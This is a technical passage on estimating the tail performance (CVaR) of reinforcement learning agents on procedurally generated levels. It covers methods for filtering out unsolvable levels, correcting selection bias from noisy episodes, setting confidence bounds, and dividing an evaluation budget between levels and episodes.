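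Averages don't have this problem. At α = 1, the formula reduces to (1 − u) times the mean over solvable levels, so every policy's mean shrinks by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. Studies that report only averages can therefore often do without a filter.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 game-like environments with randomly generated levels. The generators are designed to make every level solvable but do not guarantee it, and Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of levels in each environment are solvable. They score agents by mean return, which is hardly affected if under 1% of levels are unsolvable. But if the unsolvable share is close to 1%, the worst 1% of a random sample could consist entirely of unsolvable levels. The 99% figure applies to each environment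 as a whole, so it does not help an evaluator identify which levels to remove.

When most levels are impossible, evaluators need to filter them out even if they report only an average. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) trained agents to follow varied instructions in randomly generated rooms. When they drew instructions and rooms independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. On an unfiltered sample of such pairs, no agent could average more than 0.027, and the CVaR would be 0 for every α up to 97.3%.

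### Keeping too much and dropping too much

Keeping impossible levels lowers the score by the amount the formula gives. Dropping solvable levels usually raises it, because the levels that filters drop by mistake tend to be hard. If a filter dropped exactly the levels that policy A never completes, A's CVaR at 5% would rise from 0 to 1, whereas dropping a few easy levels would hardly change it. Dropping solvable levels is also the harder error to notice, because nothing in the remaining data looks wrong.

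An evaluator who knew u exactly could reverse the formula to find the CVaR at 5% over solvable levels without identifying the impossible ones. They would compute the CVaR at α = u + 0.05(1 − u) over all levels and multiply it by α/(α − u). In the example with 300 impossible levels, α is 7.85%, the unfiltered CVaR is 0.44, and the corrected value is 0.72. But the result is sensitive to errors in u. An evaluator who believed that 2% of the levels were impossible, when 3% were, would get 0.56. In practice, evaluators rarely know u without testing individual levels.

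### Path search

Rutherford and colleagues call a level solvable if the agent can reach the goal state. In a maze, breadth-first search can check this. The search marks the starting tile, then every open tile next to it, then every unmarked open tile next to those, and continues until it marks the goal or has no more tiles to mark. In the 15 × 15 maze it visits at most 169 tiles.

If the search runs out of tiles, no route exists, so the filter never drops a solvable maze. It can keep an impossible one only if the shortest route takes longer than the time limit. This is unlikely in a maze this small. A corridor that snakes back and forth across the whole interior is 97 tiles long. An agent that knew the way could follow it in about 110 steps, including turns, and the limit is typically 250. But an agent that sees only a 5 × 5 patch has to find the route first and may run out of time in dead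 ends.

A search over grid cells leaves out more when the agent is a robot, including its size and how it turns. In JaxNav, the navigation simulator that Rutherford and colleagues built, a square robot 0.5 m wide moves on a map of 1 m cells. The robot can stop and turn on the spot, and its diagonal is about 0.7 m, so it can follow any chain of open cells that share an edge. It cannot pass between two walls that touch at a corner, so a search that allowed diagonal moves would classify some impossible levels as solvable.

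Counting cells also ignores how the robot moves. Its top speed is 1 m per second and it turns at no more than 0.6 radians per second, so its tightest turn at full speed has a radius of about 1.7 m. It must slow down for a right-angle bend in a 1 m corridor, and a right-angle turn on the spot takes at least 2.6 seconds, or 26 simulator steps. A winding route can therefore exist but take too long to complete within the episode. A search over positions, headings and speeds would detect this, but it would require much more computation.

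A time limit can make a level unsolvable even on flat ground. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, tested controllers for five simulated four-legged robots on random terrain. An episode succeeds if the robot never falls and ends at least a set distance, scaled to its size, from its starting point. Boston Dynamics' Spot has a lower top speed for its size than the others, so in a six-second episode it would have had to cover the distance at 72% of its top speed from a standing start, while the other robots needed only 28–30% of theirs. Even a perfect walker on flat ground would have succeeded on only about half of the levels, so Gilewicz and colleagues lengthened Spot's episodes to 15.6 seconds.

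With several robots, each may have a path to its goal even if they can't all reach their goals together. Rutherford and colleagues also tested JaxNav on random levels with four robots, and checked each robot's path separately for solvability. Suppose two robots face each other in a corridor one cell wide with no side passages, and each robot's goal lies behind the other. Each could reach its goal if the other were absent, so the separate checks would keep the level. But the level is unsolvable, because two robots 0.5 m wide fill the 1 m corridor and can't pass each other.

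The separate checks never drop a level that all the robots could complete together, since a joint solution includes a path for every robot. But they would drop a level where one robot is walled in and the other three could still succeed, which matters if the evaluator counts success per robot.

A joint search over the positions of all four robots would detect the blocked corridor. JaxNav's maps are 11 × 11 cells, with walls on up to 60% of them. At 60%, about 48 cells are free, and four robots can occupy them in about 4.7 million ways. With walls on 30% of the map, there are nearly 50 million arrangements. Searching that many may be feasible for one level but takes a lot of compute for thousands.

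### Searching puzzle states

In Sokoban, a player can push crates onto marked tiles but cannot pull them, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. In *Analysis of Robustness of a Large Game Corpus*, Bazzaz and Cooper (2025) use a game of this kind to show that moving a single tile can make a solvable level unsolvable.

To decide whether a level is solvable, the search has to cover states, each of which gives the position of the player and every crate. Checking that the player can walk to the crates isn't enough, because the player may still be unable to push them into place. The search starts from the opening state, adds every state that one move can produce, and repeats this for each new state until it finds one with all the crates in place. With 100 open tiles, there are about 485,000 possible states for two crates and about 376 million for four.

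To limit time and memory, an evaluator can stop the search after a fixed number of states, such as one million. If the search finds a solution, the level is solvable. If it runs out of new states without finding one, the level is impossible. If it reaches the cap first, the level remains undecided.

Discarding the undecided levels keeps impossible ones out of the tail, but it also removes hard levels. Breadth-first search examines states in order of their distance from the start, so puzzles with long solutions are most likely to reach the cap. Many of these are probably difficult for the agent too. The score then measures performance on the worst levels that the capped search can solve, and it may change if someone reruns the test with a higher cap.

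In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train video-generating models to produce clips of mazes and Sokoban puzzles being solved. They build the data by solving each sampled starting position with a rule-based planner and rendering the solution as a video. Every puzzle in the data is therefore solvable under the planner's rules, but any puzzle the planner fails to solve is left out, even if a better planner could solve it. Each action takes up one change of frame, so the length of the clip also limits the length of the solution.

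### Tasks with keys and doors

In the study by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, agents receive instructions such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". They act in a grid of rooms containing balls, squares, keys and doors of various colours. A locked door opens only with a key of the same colour. A filter that removes unsolvable tasks can work in stages.

The first stage checks that the level contains everything the task mentions. A task that requires opening a red door fails this check in a level without doors. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues applied a similar restriction when generating tasks, letting each task refer only to objects in its level, and the share of solvable level-task pairs rose from 2.7% to 83.4%. About one pair in six was still impossible, so a filter that checked only for objects would leave the CVaR at 0 for any α up to about 16%.

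The second stage checks whether the agent can reach those objects. It searches outwards from the agent's position, collects every key it reaches, opens the doors those keys fit, and searches again until nothing new is accessible. This catches cases such as a key locked behind the only door it opens.

A level that passes both stages may still be unsolvable. Suppose the instruction is to face a red square and then face a locked blue door, and the only red square is behind the only blue door. The level contains both objects, and the agent can reach each of them. But the agent must unlock the door to reach the square, and then no locked blue door remains. Checking each step separately would wrongly keep this level.

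A simple reachability check can also drop solvable levels. If it treats every object as a fixed obstacle, it will reject a level where a ball blocks a doorway, even though the agent could pick up the ball and move it.

An exact filter must search over complete states, including the position of every object, the condition of every door and the agent's progress through the task. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues note that guaranteeing that a problem is solvable may require solving it.

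A solvable level can become impossible during an episode. In one hand-designed problem, the agent must face a square, but choosing the one behind a locked blue door is a mistake, because unlocking that door makes the task impossible. This level belongs in the test. The filter should check whether a solution exists at the start, since an agent that makes a solvable level impossible has made a mistake.

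### Levels built with a solution

A generator can build levels that are certain to have a solution, instead of testing them once they are finished. In a maze, it can draw a route through and place walls only outside that route. In Sokoban, it can start with the crates on their targets and pull them away, so that reversing the moves solves the puzzle.

Bazzaz and Cooper use a constraint-based generator, which searches for an arrangement of tiles that satisfies all of a game's rules. Their collection covers four games and includes more than 20,000 levels of a cave game with keys and doors and 10,000 of the crate-pushing game. It contains solvable and unsolvable levels, along with solutions.

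Building a solution into each level rules out impossible levels as long as the generator and the game follow the same rules. But later edits can make a level impossible, for example by removing a key needed to open a door. Methods such as ACCEL, which edit existing levels, would therefore need to recheck each level after every edit.

More seriously, a generator that starts from a route changes the level distribution, whereas a filter that discards impossible levels preserves the relative frequencies of the rest. Suppose the generator picks uniformly among routes of equal length, then places walls at random elsewhere. An open maze that contains ten of these routes can arise in ten ways and a maze with a single route in only one, so the open maze is ten times as likely. The original random generator might produce the two equally often. If single-route mazes are harder for the agent, its CVaR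 will look better than it would on a filtered random sample.

Limiting the solutions a generator looks for can exclude solvable levels. For example, a generator that looks only for solutions of up to 100 moves will never produce a level whose shortest solution takes 101.

### Levels that some trained policy has completed

Searching for a solution is much harder for legged robots on rough ground, because success depends on a long series of contacts between the feet and the terrain. Gilewicz and colleagues instead count a level as solvable if at least one of their trained policies completes it.

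They trained 14 methods with five seeds each, which gave 70 policies per robot. Every policy attempted each level in two independent passes of four episodes. A level counted as solvable if any policy for that robot succeeded at least once in the first pass. Scores came from the second pass, so a lucky success that admitted a level did not count towards the score on that level. They then repeated the calculation with the passes swapped and averaged the two results.

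The filter drops levels that are solvable but very difficult for the policies tested. Each pass contains 280 attempts per level. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the filter drops the level about 6% of the time. With a 0.1% chance, it drops the level about three times in four. If only one of the 70 policies can complete a level, and it succeeds 20% of the time, the level gets four useful attempts and the filter drops it 41% of the time.

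A success proves that the level is possible under the conditions of that attempt. But each episode has its own walking command, and some commands make success impossible. For example, a robot told to turn walks in a curve and may finish too close to its starting point. Gilewicz and colleagues calculate that a robot following its commands perfectly would reach the required distance on 62% of levels for Spot, 70% for Unitree's Go1 and Go2, and 95% for Google's Barkour. One success with a favourable command is enough to label a level solvable, even if the best possible success rate over all commands is far below 1. On such a level, 1 minus the success rate overstates the policy's regret.

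Dividing the published average over all levels by the average over the kept levels gives a rough estimate of the share of levels the filter kept. On terrain of full difficulty, the best averages for Wrocław University's W01-TEK robot are 43.5% before filtering and 44.4% after, which suggests that the filter kept about 98% of levels. For Go2 the figures are 4.4% and 8.6%, so it kept only about half. The filter cannot show whether the other half are impossible for Go2 or just too hard for 70 policies that almost always failed on this terrain.

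Counting a level as solvable only if a tested policy completes it also makes each method's score depend on the other methods in the comparison. Suppose the tested policies complete 50 levels between them, and one method averages 0.6 on those. A stronger method is then added and completes another 20 levels, on which the first method always fails. The first method's average falls to 30/70, or 0.43, although its policies have not changed. Gilewicz and colleagues therefore treat the filtered scores as comparable only for the same robot.

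Combining trained policies with a search can reduce these problems. If any policy completes a level that a capped search left undecided, that level is solvable. Every tested policy has failed every attempt on the levels that remain undecided. Including all of these levels in the score gives a lower bound on the sample's CVaR, and excluding them all gives an upper bound.

For instance, suppose that 9,000 levels are known to be solvable and 200 are undecided. A policy averages 0.7 on its worst 450 known solvable levels, 0.6 on the worst 260 of those, and 0 on the undecided levels. Without the undecided levels, its CVaR at 5% is 0.7. With them, the worst 5% consists of the 200 undecided levels and the worst 260 solvable ones, so the CVaR is 0.34. Reporting the range from 0.34 to 0.7 shows how much the result depends on the undecided levels.

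### Levels that the agent has not yet completed

During training, a method may have to judge quickly whether thousands of new levels are solvable. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) uses a very simple test, which classes a level as "approximately unsolvable" if the agent has never completed it.

Mead and colleagues set a level's training score to zero until the agent has completed it at least once. They argue that exact tests of solvability are often intractable in complex environments. They need some test because their regret estimate relies on the agent's own predictions of future return. If the agent overestimates its prospects on an impossible level, the level appears to offer a large improvement. Older regret estimates tend to give impossible levels low scores without an explicit test, but they do so by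 favouring levels where the agent already succeeds.

This rule keeps impossible levels out, but it also rejects every solvable level that the agent has not yet solved. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, those levels can have the maximum regret of 1, yet their training score is 0. Learnability has the same problem, since p(1 − p) is 0 when the success rate p is 0.

The error does less harm in training than in evaluation, because an agent that improves on easier levels may later complete one it used to fail, making that level eligible. Mead and colleagues found that their regret estimate improved both PLR and ACCEL over the older estimates in mazes where some goals lie behind a locked door. That comparison tests the whole estimate, so it does not isolate the effect of the zero-score rule.

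Leaving impossible levels in can be worse. Rutherford and colleagues' oracle method, which ranks levels by failure rate, worked well when all levels were solvable but poorly when some were impossible, because it prioritized the impossible ones. In Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' experiments, the regret estimates in PLR and ACCEL filtered out many of the unsolvable pairs. Only 2.7% of newly generated pairs were solvable, but the solvable share of the stored training pairs rose to nearly 100% during training.

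Excluding levels that the agent has never completed would defeat the purpose of the test, because the levels it always fails would no longer count and policy A would receive a perfect score.

Some research on language models uses "solvability" to mean the agent's success rate. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, define the solvability of a mathematics problem as the probability that the current model answers it correctly, and estimate it from 32 sampled responses. Solvability in this sense changes as the model learns, and even a school mathematics problem with a known answer can have a solvability of 0 if the model keeps getting it wrong.

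### Levels that no single policy can master together

All of these filters test levels one at a time, so they can keep a set of levels that no single policy could complete reliably, such as the two versions of the forked corridor. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* uses a similar pair of T-shaped mazes, which look the same to the agent but have the goal in opposite arms. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and choosing the wrong arm earns −1, so a policy that picks an arm at random has a regret of 1 in each maze. This regret is irreducible because no policy can lower it in both mazes.

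A path search keeps both mazes because each has a clear route to its goal. A filter based on trained policies also keeps both if one policy always turns left and another always turns right. Each maze then has a policy that completes it, although no single policy completes both.

Suppose each of the two T-mazes makes up 5% of a test and the agent always completes the other 90% of levels. If it picks an arm at random, its CVaR is 0.5 at both 5% and 10%. If it always turns left, its CVaR is still 0.5 at 10% but 0 at 5%. Both policies have a mean success rate of 0.95. Any policy averages 0.5 over the two mazes, so no training method can raise CVaR above 0.5 at α = 10% or below.

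The result can also depend on how evaluators run the policy. Gilewicz and colleagues, for example, remove the randomness from a policy's actions during evaluation. In the T-mazes, a policy that turns left 51% of the time would then always turn left, and its CVaR at 5% would fall from 0.49 to 0.

In training, such mazes cause regret stagnation because the adversary keeps proposing them. The paper's remedy is to train in rounds. The first round finds a minimax-regret policy. The second keeps that policy's behaviour unchanged in every situation that can arise on the levels the adversary used, then runs the game again on the remaining levels. Later rounds repeat this. At equilibrium, each round leaves regret on the earlier levels unchanged and cannot increase the highest regret among the others. The agent can therefore learn to complete ordinary mazes, which it can distinguish from the T-mazes,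 without changing what it does at the fork.

Removing the T-mazes from the evaluation would hide failures that will occur whenever the agent meets such forks in deployment. But keeping them makes some failures unavoidable, so a low CVaR no longer shows that a better policy exists. If evaluators can identify such groups of levels, they can report the agent's success rate on them separately, alongside the best rate any single policy could achieve.

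## Estimating the tail from a limited number of episodes

After filtering out the impossible levels, evaluators can still only estimate the agent's success rate on each remaining level. An agent that completes a level 90% of the time will succeed in seven or fewer of ten episodes about 7% of the time. Over thousands of levels, such errors cancel in the mean but not in the tail, because sorting by observed success rate moves the levels on which the agent was unlucky toward the bottom.

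### The sampling protocol

Rutherford and colleagues estimate CVaR as follows.

1. Draw random levels until 10,000 solvable ones have been collected.
2. Take the policy from one training seed, run it for 10 episodes on each level and record its success rate there.
3. Sort the levels by that success rate and select the lowest fraction α.
4. Run fresh episodes on the selected levels only.
5. Average the success rate over the fresh episodes. This is the policy's estimated CVaR at α.
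6. Repeat for other values of α and for every seed, then report the mean and standard error over seeds.

They trained ten seeds per method for mazes and single-robot navigation, and five for their other two tasks. Step 2 takes 100,000 episodes per policy. At α = 1%, step 4 adds only 1,000 more, with ten fresh episodes on each selected level. Step 4 is meant to reduce selection bias, the error that arises when the same noisy episodes are used both to pick the worst levels and to score them.

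### Selection bias

Gilewicz and colleagues measured this error at α = 25% in a simulation with 2,000 levels and four episodes per level. The true success rate was 0.5 on every level, so the true CVaR is 0.5 at every α.

The binomial distribution gives the share of levels expected at each score.

| Successes in four episodes | Observed success rate | Share of levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.25% |
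| 1 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 4 | 1 | 6.25% |

The worst 25% consists of the 6.25% of levels with no successes and another 18.75% with one success. Their average observed success rate is (6.25 × 0 + 18.75 × 0.25)/25 = 0.1875, and the simulation gave 0.19. The levels are all equally hard, but an evaluator who took this figure at face value would conclude that the agent has a serious weakness.

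Adding episodes reduces the error slowly when levels are this similar. The same calculation gives 0.30 with ten episodes per level and about 0.44 with 100.

Gilewicz and colleagues avoid the problem by cross-fitting. As in their solvability filter, they use one pass of four episodes to select levels and the other to score them, then swap the passes and average the two results. Bad luck in the first pass does not carry over to the second, so the simulated estimate rises to 0.49. With 2,000 levels, its standard error is about 0.009, so the remaining gap of 0.01 is consistent with chance.

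Cross-fitting and the protocol of Rutherford and colleagues both score levels on episodes that were not used to select them. Cross-fitting runs both passes on every level, so the same data can be used for any α. Averaging the two directions also gives a less variable estimate than either alone, as *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) notes for the corresponding estimator of a maximum. But each ranking uses only half of the episodes. The protocol of Rutherford and colleagues runs fresh episodes only on the selected levels, which leaves nearly all of the episodes for ranking.

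### Errors that fresh episodes leave in place

Fresh episodes give a fair score to whichever levels the ranking selected, but the ranking may have selected the wrong ones.

Suppose the agent's success rate is 0.9 on 90% of levels and 0.5 on the other 10%, so the true CVaR at α = 10% is 0.5. With 10,000 levels and four ranking episodes on each, the expected numbers of levels, rounded, are as follows.

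| Successes in four episodes | Levels with p = 0.9 | Levels with p = 0.5 | Selected for the worst 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 63 | All |
| 1 | 32 | 250 | All |
| 2 | 437 | 375 | 654 of 812 |
| 3 | 2,624 | 250 | None |
| 4 | 5,905 | 63 | None |

Scoring the selected levels on the same four episodes gives (282 × 0.25 + 654 × 0.5)/1,000, or about 0.40, which is too low. If ties are broken at random, about 614 of the selected levels have a true success rate of 0.5 and 386 have a rate of 0.9. Fresh episodes therefore average 0.614 × 0.5 + 0.386 × 0.9, or about 0.65, which is too high. A million fresh episodes on each selected level would make this estimate more precise but no less biased. Cross-fitting with four episodes per pass also gives about 0.65, because the same error occurs in each direction.

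What helps is more ranking episodes.

| Ranking episodes per level | Share of selected levels with p = 0.9 | Same-episode reading | Fresh-episode reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39% | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 16% | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 40 | 0.3% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two errors have the same directions for any set of N levels. The true CVaR is the lowest average success rate of any αN of the levels. Fresh episodes estimate the average for one particular choice of αN levels, which can't be below the lowest, so the fresh-episode estimate is on average at or above the CVaR. The same-episode estimate is the lowest *observed* average of any αN levels, so it can't exceed the observed average on the levels that are truly worst. The expected value of that average is the CVaR, so the same-episode estimate is on average at or below it.

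*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (Van Hasselt, 2013) proved the equivalent results for the largest of several unknown means, where the biases have the opposite signs. Taking the largest sample average overestimates the maximum, while selecting on one set of data and scoring on another underestimates it. The underestimate disappears when all the means are equal, which is why cross-fitting did so well in the simulation with 2,000 identical levels.

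No estimator of CVaR is unbiased for all success rates. Take two levels and α = 50%, so that CVaR is the smaller of the success rates p₁ and p₂. For any estimator based on a fixed number of episodes, the expected value is a polynomial in p₁ and p₂. A polynomial is smooth, but the smaller of two numbers has a kink where they are equal, so the two functions cannot be equal for all values of p₁ and p₂. Van Hasselt describes essentially this argument and cites earlier proofs for normal distributions and other families.

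Fresh episodes aren't always more accurate either. In the example with two kinds of level and four ranking episodes, the same-episode reading is 0.10 too low and the fresh-episode reading is 0.15 too high. With identical levels, the same-episode reading is off by 0.31 and the fresh-episode reading is right on average. Van Hasselt likewise found cases where the separate-data estimator has the larger bias. An evaluator who doesn't know how the true success rates are distributed can report both readings, since on average the CVaR for the sampled levels lies between them.

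An evaluator could also divide the episodes unequally. With eight episodes per level, they could rank the levels on seven, score on the eighth, and repeat with each episode held out in turn. In the example, the expected reading would be 0.59, compared with 0.65 for two passes of four. Van Hasselt analyses this trade-off, in which ranking on more of the data reduces the bias but scoring on less of it can make the estimate more variable. Averaging over the held-out episodes reduces the variability but does not remove any bias.

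### Checking whether the ranking means anything

For the quadruped W01-TEK, Gilewicz and colleagues found that cross-fitted CVaRs at 25% were about equal to the mean success rates. For one method, the CVaR was 90.3% and the mean 89.9%. A true CVaR cannot be higher than the mean, so the ranking from four episodes had found no repeatable difference between levels. Noise could still hide modest differences, but not a large group of levels on which the robot always fails. If the robot always failed on 5% of levels, those levels would all have zero successes and fall in the worst quarter. They would make up a fifth of that quarter and hold the CVaR to 80% or less.

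A more direct check is to estimate how much the true success rates vary between levels. The variance of the observed rates is too large because it includes noise from the episodes. If p̂ is the observed rate on a level after n episodes, subtracting the average of p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1) over the levels corrects for this. In the example with two kinds of level, the observed variance with four episodes is about 0.041 and the true variance is 0.0144, so noise accounts for about two thirds of the observed variance, whereas it accounts for all of it with 2,000 identical levels.

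Statisticians call the corrected quantity the variance of a conditional expectation. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) develops estimators for it and shows how to divide a fixed budget between scenarios and repeated samples within each one. Its allocation uses more scenarios when most of the total variation comes from differences between them.

### Tied levels

The cut-off for the tail usually falls inside a group of levels with the same observed rate. The choice among these tied levels can change the tail's score on fresh episodes, because their true rates may differ, but not its score on the episodes used to select it, where they all contribute the same amount.

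In the example above, 812 levels have two successes, but only 654 places remain. A sorting program that keeps tied levels in their original order would take the first 654. This is harmless if the order is random. But if the generator produced levels in order of increasing wall count, the program would take those with the fewest walls, which may be the easiest of the tied group.

An evaluator can break ties at random, or run fresh episodes on all 812 levels and give each a weight of 654/812. Weighting avoids the extra randomness but requires running 158 more levels. Breaking ties by the fresh results would bring selection bias back.

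Ties become a bigger problem as agents improve. If an agent fails at least once on only 50 of 10,000 levels, the worst 1% consists of those 50 and another 50 chosen arbitrarily from the 9,950 with perfect scores. More ranking episodes would separate some of the tied levels, or the evaluator could report a smaller α.

### The number of levels in the tail

At α = 0.1%, the tail of a 10,000-level test contains only ten levels. An estimate based on so few depends heavily on which levels were drawn, even if the evaluator measures each one perfectly.

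Let q be the success rate at the cut-off and s² the variance of success rates within the tail. For a large sample of N levels with known success rates, the standard error of the estimated CVaR is approximately

√{ [s² + (1 − α)(q − CVaR)²] / (αN) }

The first term is the ordinary uncertainty in an average of αN values. The second arises because which values fall in the tail also varies from sample to sample. Dividing the standard deviation within the tail by √(αN) omits this second term. Noise in the scoring episodes adds another term.

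Suppose that half of the levels in the tail always fail and every other level always succeeds, so that the true CVaR is 0.5.

| α | Levels in the tail, out of 10,000 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.07 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.22 |

At 0.1%, an interval of two standard errors on either side of the estimate runs from about 0.05 to 0.95. The evaluator would need 100,000 levels to match the precision of the 1% row.

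Estimates for small tails are also too high on average, because a sample can miss the worst levels. Suppose an agent always fails on exactly 0.1% of levels and always completes the rest. Its true CVaR at 0.1% is 0. A sample of 1,000 levels has one level in that tail. There is a 37% chance that the sample contains no failing level, so the estimate is 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.37. The average estimate falls to about 0.13 with 10,000 levels and about 0.04 with 100,000. Noisy episodes don't cause this error, and only drawing more levels reduces it. Drawing hard levels more often than the level distribution does, and then correcting for it, can put more of them in the tail.

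### Confidence intervals

The bootstrap is a common way to get a confidence interval. The evaluator draws N levels from the test with replacement, repeats the whole ranking and scoring procedure on them, and does this thousands of times. The spread of the results approximates the uncertainty due to which levels were sampled. The bootstrap does not correct the biases described above, and it becomes unreliable when the tail contains only a few levels.

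Some bounds hold for any distribution of success rates. One follows from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far a sample's cumulative distribution can stray from the true one. With 95% confidence, the true share of levels at or below any given success rate exceeds the share in the sample by at most

ε = √(ln 20 / (2N))

For 10,000 levels, ε is about 1.2%. In the worst case consistent with this limit, an extra 1.2% of levels have a success rate of 0, which gives

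CVaR at α ≥ ((α − ε)/α) × sample CVaR at α − ε

At α = 5%, the lower limit is about three quarters of the sample's CVaR at α = 3.8%. At α = 1%, ε is larger than α, so the limit is 0 however well the agent did. With this method, a positive limit at α = 1% would require about 15,000 test levels.

Evaluators can apply this bound to the noisy same-episode success rates without running new episodes. Noise in the rates can only lower their CVaR, so a valid lower bound on the CVaR of the noisy rates also holds for the CVaR of the true rates.

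*Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2019) derives distribution-free bounds and compares them with the previous best, published by Brown in 2007. It proves that its lower bound is strictly tighter. Its upper bound can be looser, but was significantly tighter in most of its experiments. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) restates the two theorems, which require independent samples and a known limit on one side of the variable. Both papers measure losses in the upper tail, so their upper bounds become lower bounds for success rates, and vice versa. The labels are easy to confuse, and *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrects a definition in the original paper that averaged the wrong tail.

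Bounds that adapt to rare failures can be much more informative. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) proves one for losses between 0 and 1. It depends on the sample size N only through αN, the number of levels in the tail, and it tightens as the CVaR of the loss approaches 0. If an agent has no failures on 10,000 levels, this bound guarantees with 95% confidence that its 1% CVaR is at least 0.87, while the previous method gives no guarantee.

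Training seeds are a separate source of uncertainty. If every seed's policy runs on the same 10,000 levels, the standard error over seeds covers differences between policies and most of the noise from episodes, but not the error from sampling the levels, because all the seeds share them. A 95% t-interval extends 2.8 standard errors either side of the mean with five seeds and 2.3 with ten, so doubling a published standard error gives an interval that is too narrow.

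### When no level fails

An agent may complete every level in a test. The test still can't show that it completes every level the generator could produce.

If the agent always fails on a share f of levels, the chance that N independently drawn levels include none of them is (1 − f)^N. This chance falls below 5% when f exceeds about 3/N. So if the agent fails on none of the N levels, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it always fails on no more than about 3/N of all levels. For 10,000 levels, this limit is 0.03%. The limit rises to about 4.7/N if the agent fails on one level, and to about 10.5/N if it fails on five.

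Here N is the number of levels, not episodes. Running each of 10,000 levels ten times does not lower the limit to 3/100,000, because the repeated runs add no new levels to the test.

The same reasoning gives a bound on CVaR that also covers levels where the agent fails only sometimes. Take one episode from each of the N levels. If all of them succeed, the mean failure rate over the level distribution is at most 3/N with 95% confidence. Even if all of that failure lies in the worst fraction α of levels, the average failure rate there is at most 3/(αN), so

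CVaR at α ≥ 1 − 3/(αN)

For 10,000 levels, the bound is 0.97 at α = 1%, 0.7 at 0.1%, and 0 at 0.03% or below. A perfect record on 10,000 levels is therefore strong evidence about the worst 1% of levels, but hardly any evidence about the worst one in 10,000.

### Dividing a budget between levels and episodes

With a fixed number of episodes, an evaluator can run more levels, which reduces sampling error, or more episodes on each level, which improves the ranking. Banks face an equivalent problem when they use nested simulation to estimate a portfolio's risk. They simulate many market scenarios, then run further simulations within each one to estimate what the portfolio would be worth. Each scenario corresponds to a level, and each simulation within it to an episode.

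Gordy and Juneja (2008), in *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement*, show that the bias in CVaR from using the same noisy samples to rank and score is proportional to 1/n for large n, where n is the number of inner samples. It is larger when more scenarios lie near the cut-off and when those scenarios are noisier. The variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/N. If the total budget is B = Nn, the mean squared error is approximately

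Vn/B + b²/n²

where V and b are constants that depend on the problem. Setting the derivative to zero gives n = (2b²B/V)^(1/3). The best n therefore grows with the cube root of the budget, and the best N with its two-thirds power. With eight times as many episodes, an evaluator should double the number per level and quadruple the number of levels.

In an example with normal distributions, Gordy and Juneja estimated the probability of a loss in the worst 1%. With a budget of 1,024 inner samples, the best split was more than 165 scenarios with fewer than six samples each. When they multiplied the budget by 64, the best number of scenarios rose about 16-fold and the best number of samples per scenario roughly quadrupled.

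The rule describes how the division should change with the budget, but choosing n also requires V and b. *Risk Quantification in Stochastic Simulation under Input Uncertainty* (2015), which reaches the same proportions for CVaR, suggests using a small part of the budget for a pilot run to estimate the unknown variances.

In the example with two kinds of level, suppose an evaluator divides 100,000 ranking episodes among levels and uses fresh episodes for scoring. The expected reading at α = 10% is 0.65 with 25,000 levels and four episodes each, and about 0.56 with 10,000 levels and ten episodes each. With 2,500 levels and 40 episodes each, it is about 0.51, with a standard error of roughly 0.02, so this division is the best of the three. But a good division for α = 10% can be a poor one for smaller tails, because 2,500 levels would leave only 25 in the worst 1%.

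If both the agent and the environment are deterministic, every episode on a level has the same outcome, so one episode per level is enough. The rest of the budget should go to more levels.

#### Spending more episodes near the cut-off

An equal division wastes episodes on levels that are clearly outside the tail. Gordy and Juneja propose running a few inner samples in every scenario, stopping where the result is clearly on the safe side of the threshold, and running more in the others. *Sample Recycling for Nested Simulation with Application in Portfolio Risk Measurement* (2022) describes another scheme, from 2011, that allocates inner samples among the scenarios sequentially.

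In the example, an evaluator could run four episodes on each of 10,000 levels, set aside the 5,967 levels where the agent succeeds every time, and run 15 more episodes on each of the rest. This takes about 100,500 episodes. Ranking the remaining levels on all 19 episodes and scoring the worst 1,000 on fresh episodes gives an expected estimate of 0.53, compared with 0.56 for ten episodes on every level. Most of the remaining error comes from about 63 levels where the agent is weak but succeeds four times by luck, so they are set aside in the first stage. A more cautious rule would keep more of these levels but require more episodes.

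#### Correcting the bias afterwards

Another approach is to estimate the bias and subtract it, which Gordy and Juneja do with the jackknife. In its simplest form, the evaluator computes one estimate from all n episodes and one from each half, then doubles the full estimate and subtracts the average of the two half estimates. This cancels an error proportional to 1/n. In their example, with 32 inner samples, the jackknife cut the bias in a tail probability of 1% from 0.09 percentage points to about −0.003, but raised the standard deviation per scenario from 0.104 to 0.128.

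The correction assumes that scenario values are spread smoothly around the cut-off, but success rates may not be. In the example with two kinds of level, the same-episode reading is 0.47 with eight episodes and 0.40 with four. The jackknife gives 2 × 0.47 − 0.40 = 0.54, which is further from the true value of 0.5 than the uncorrected 0.47.

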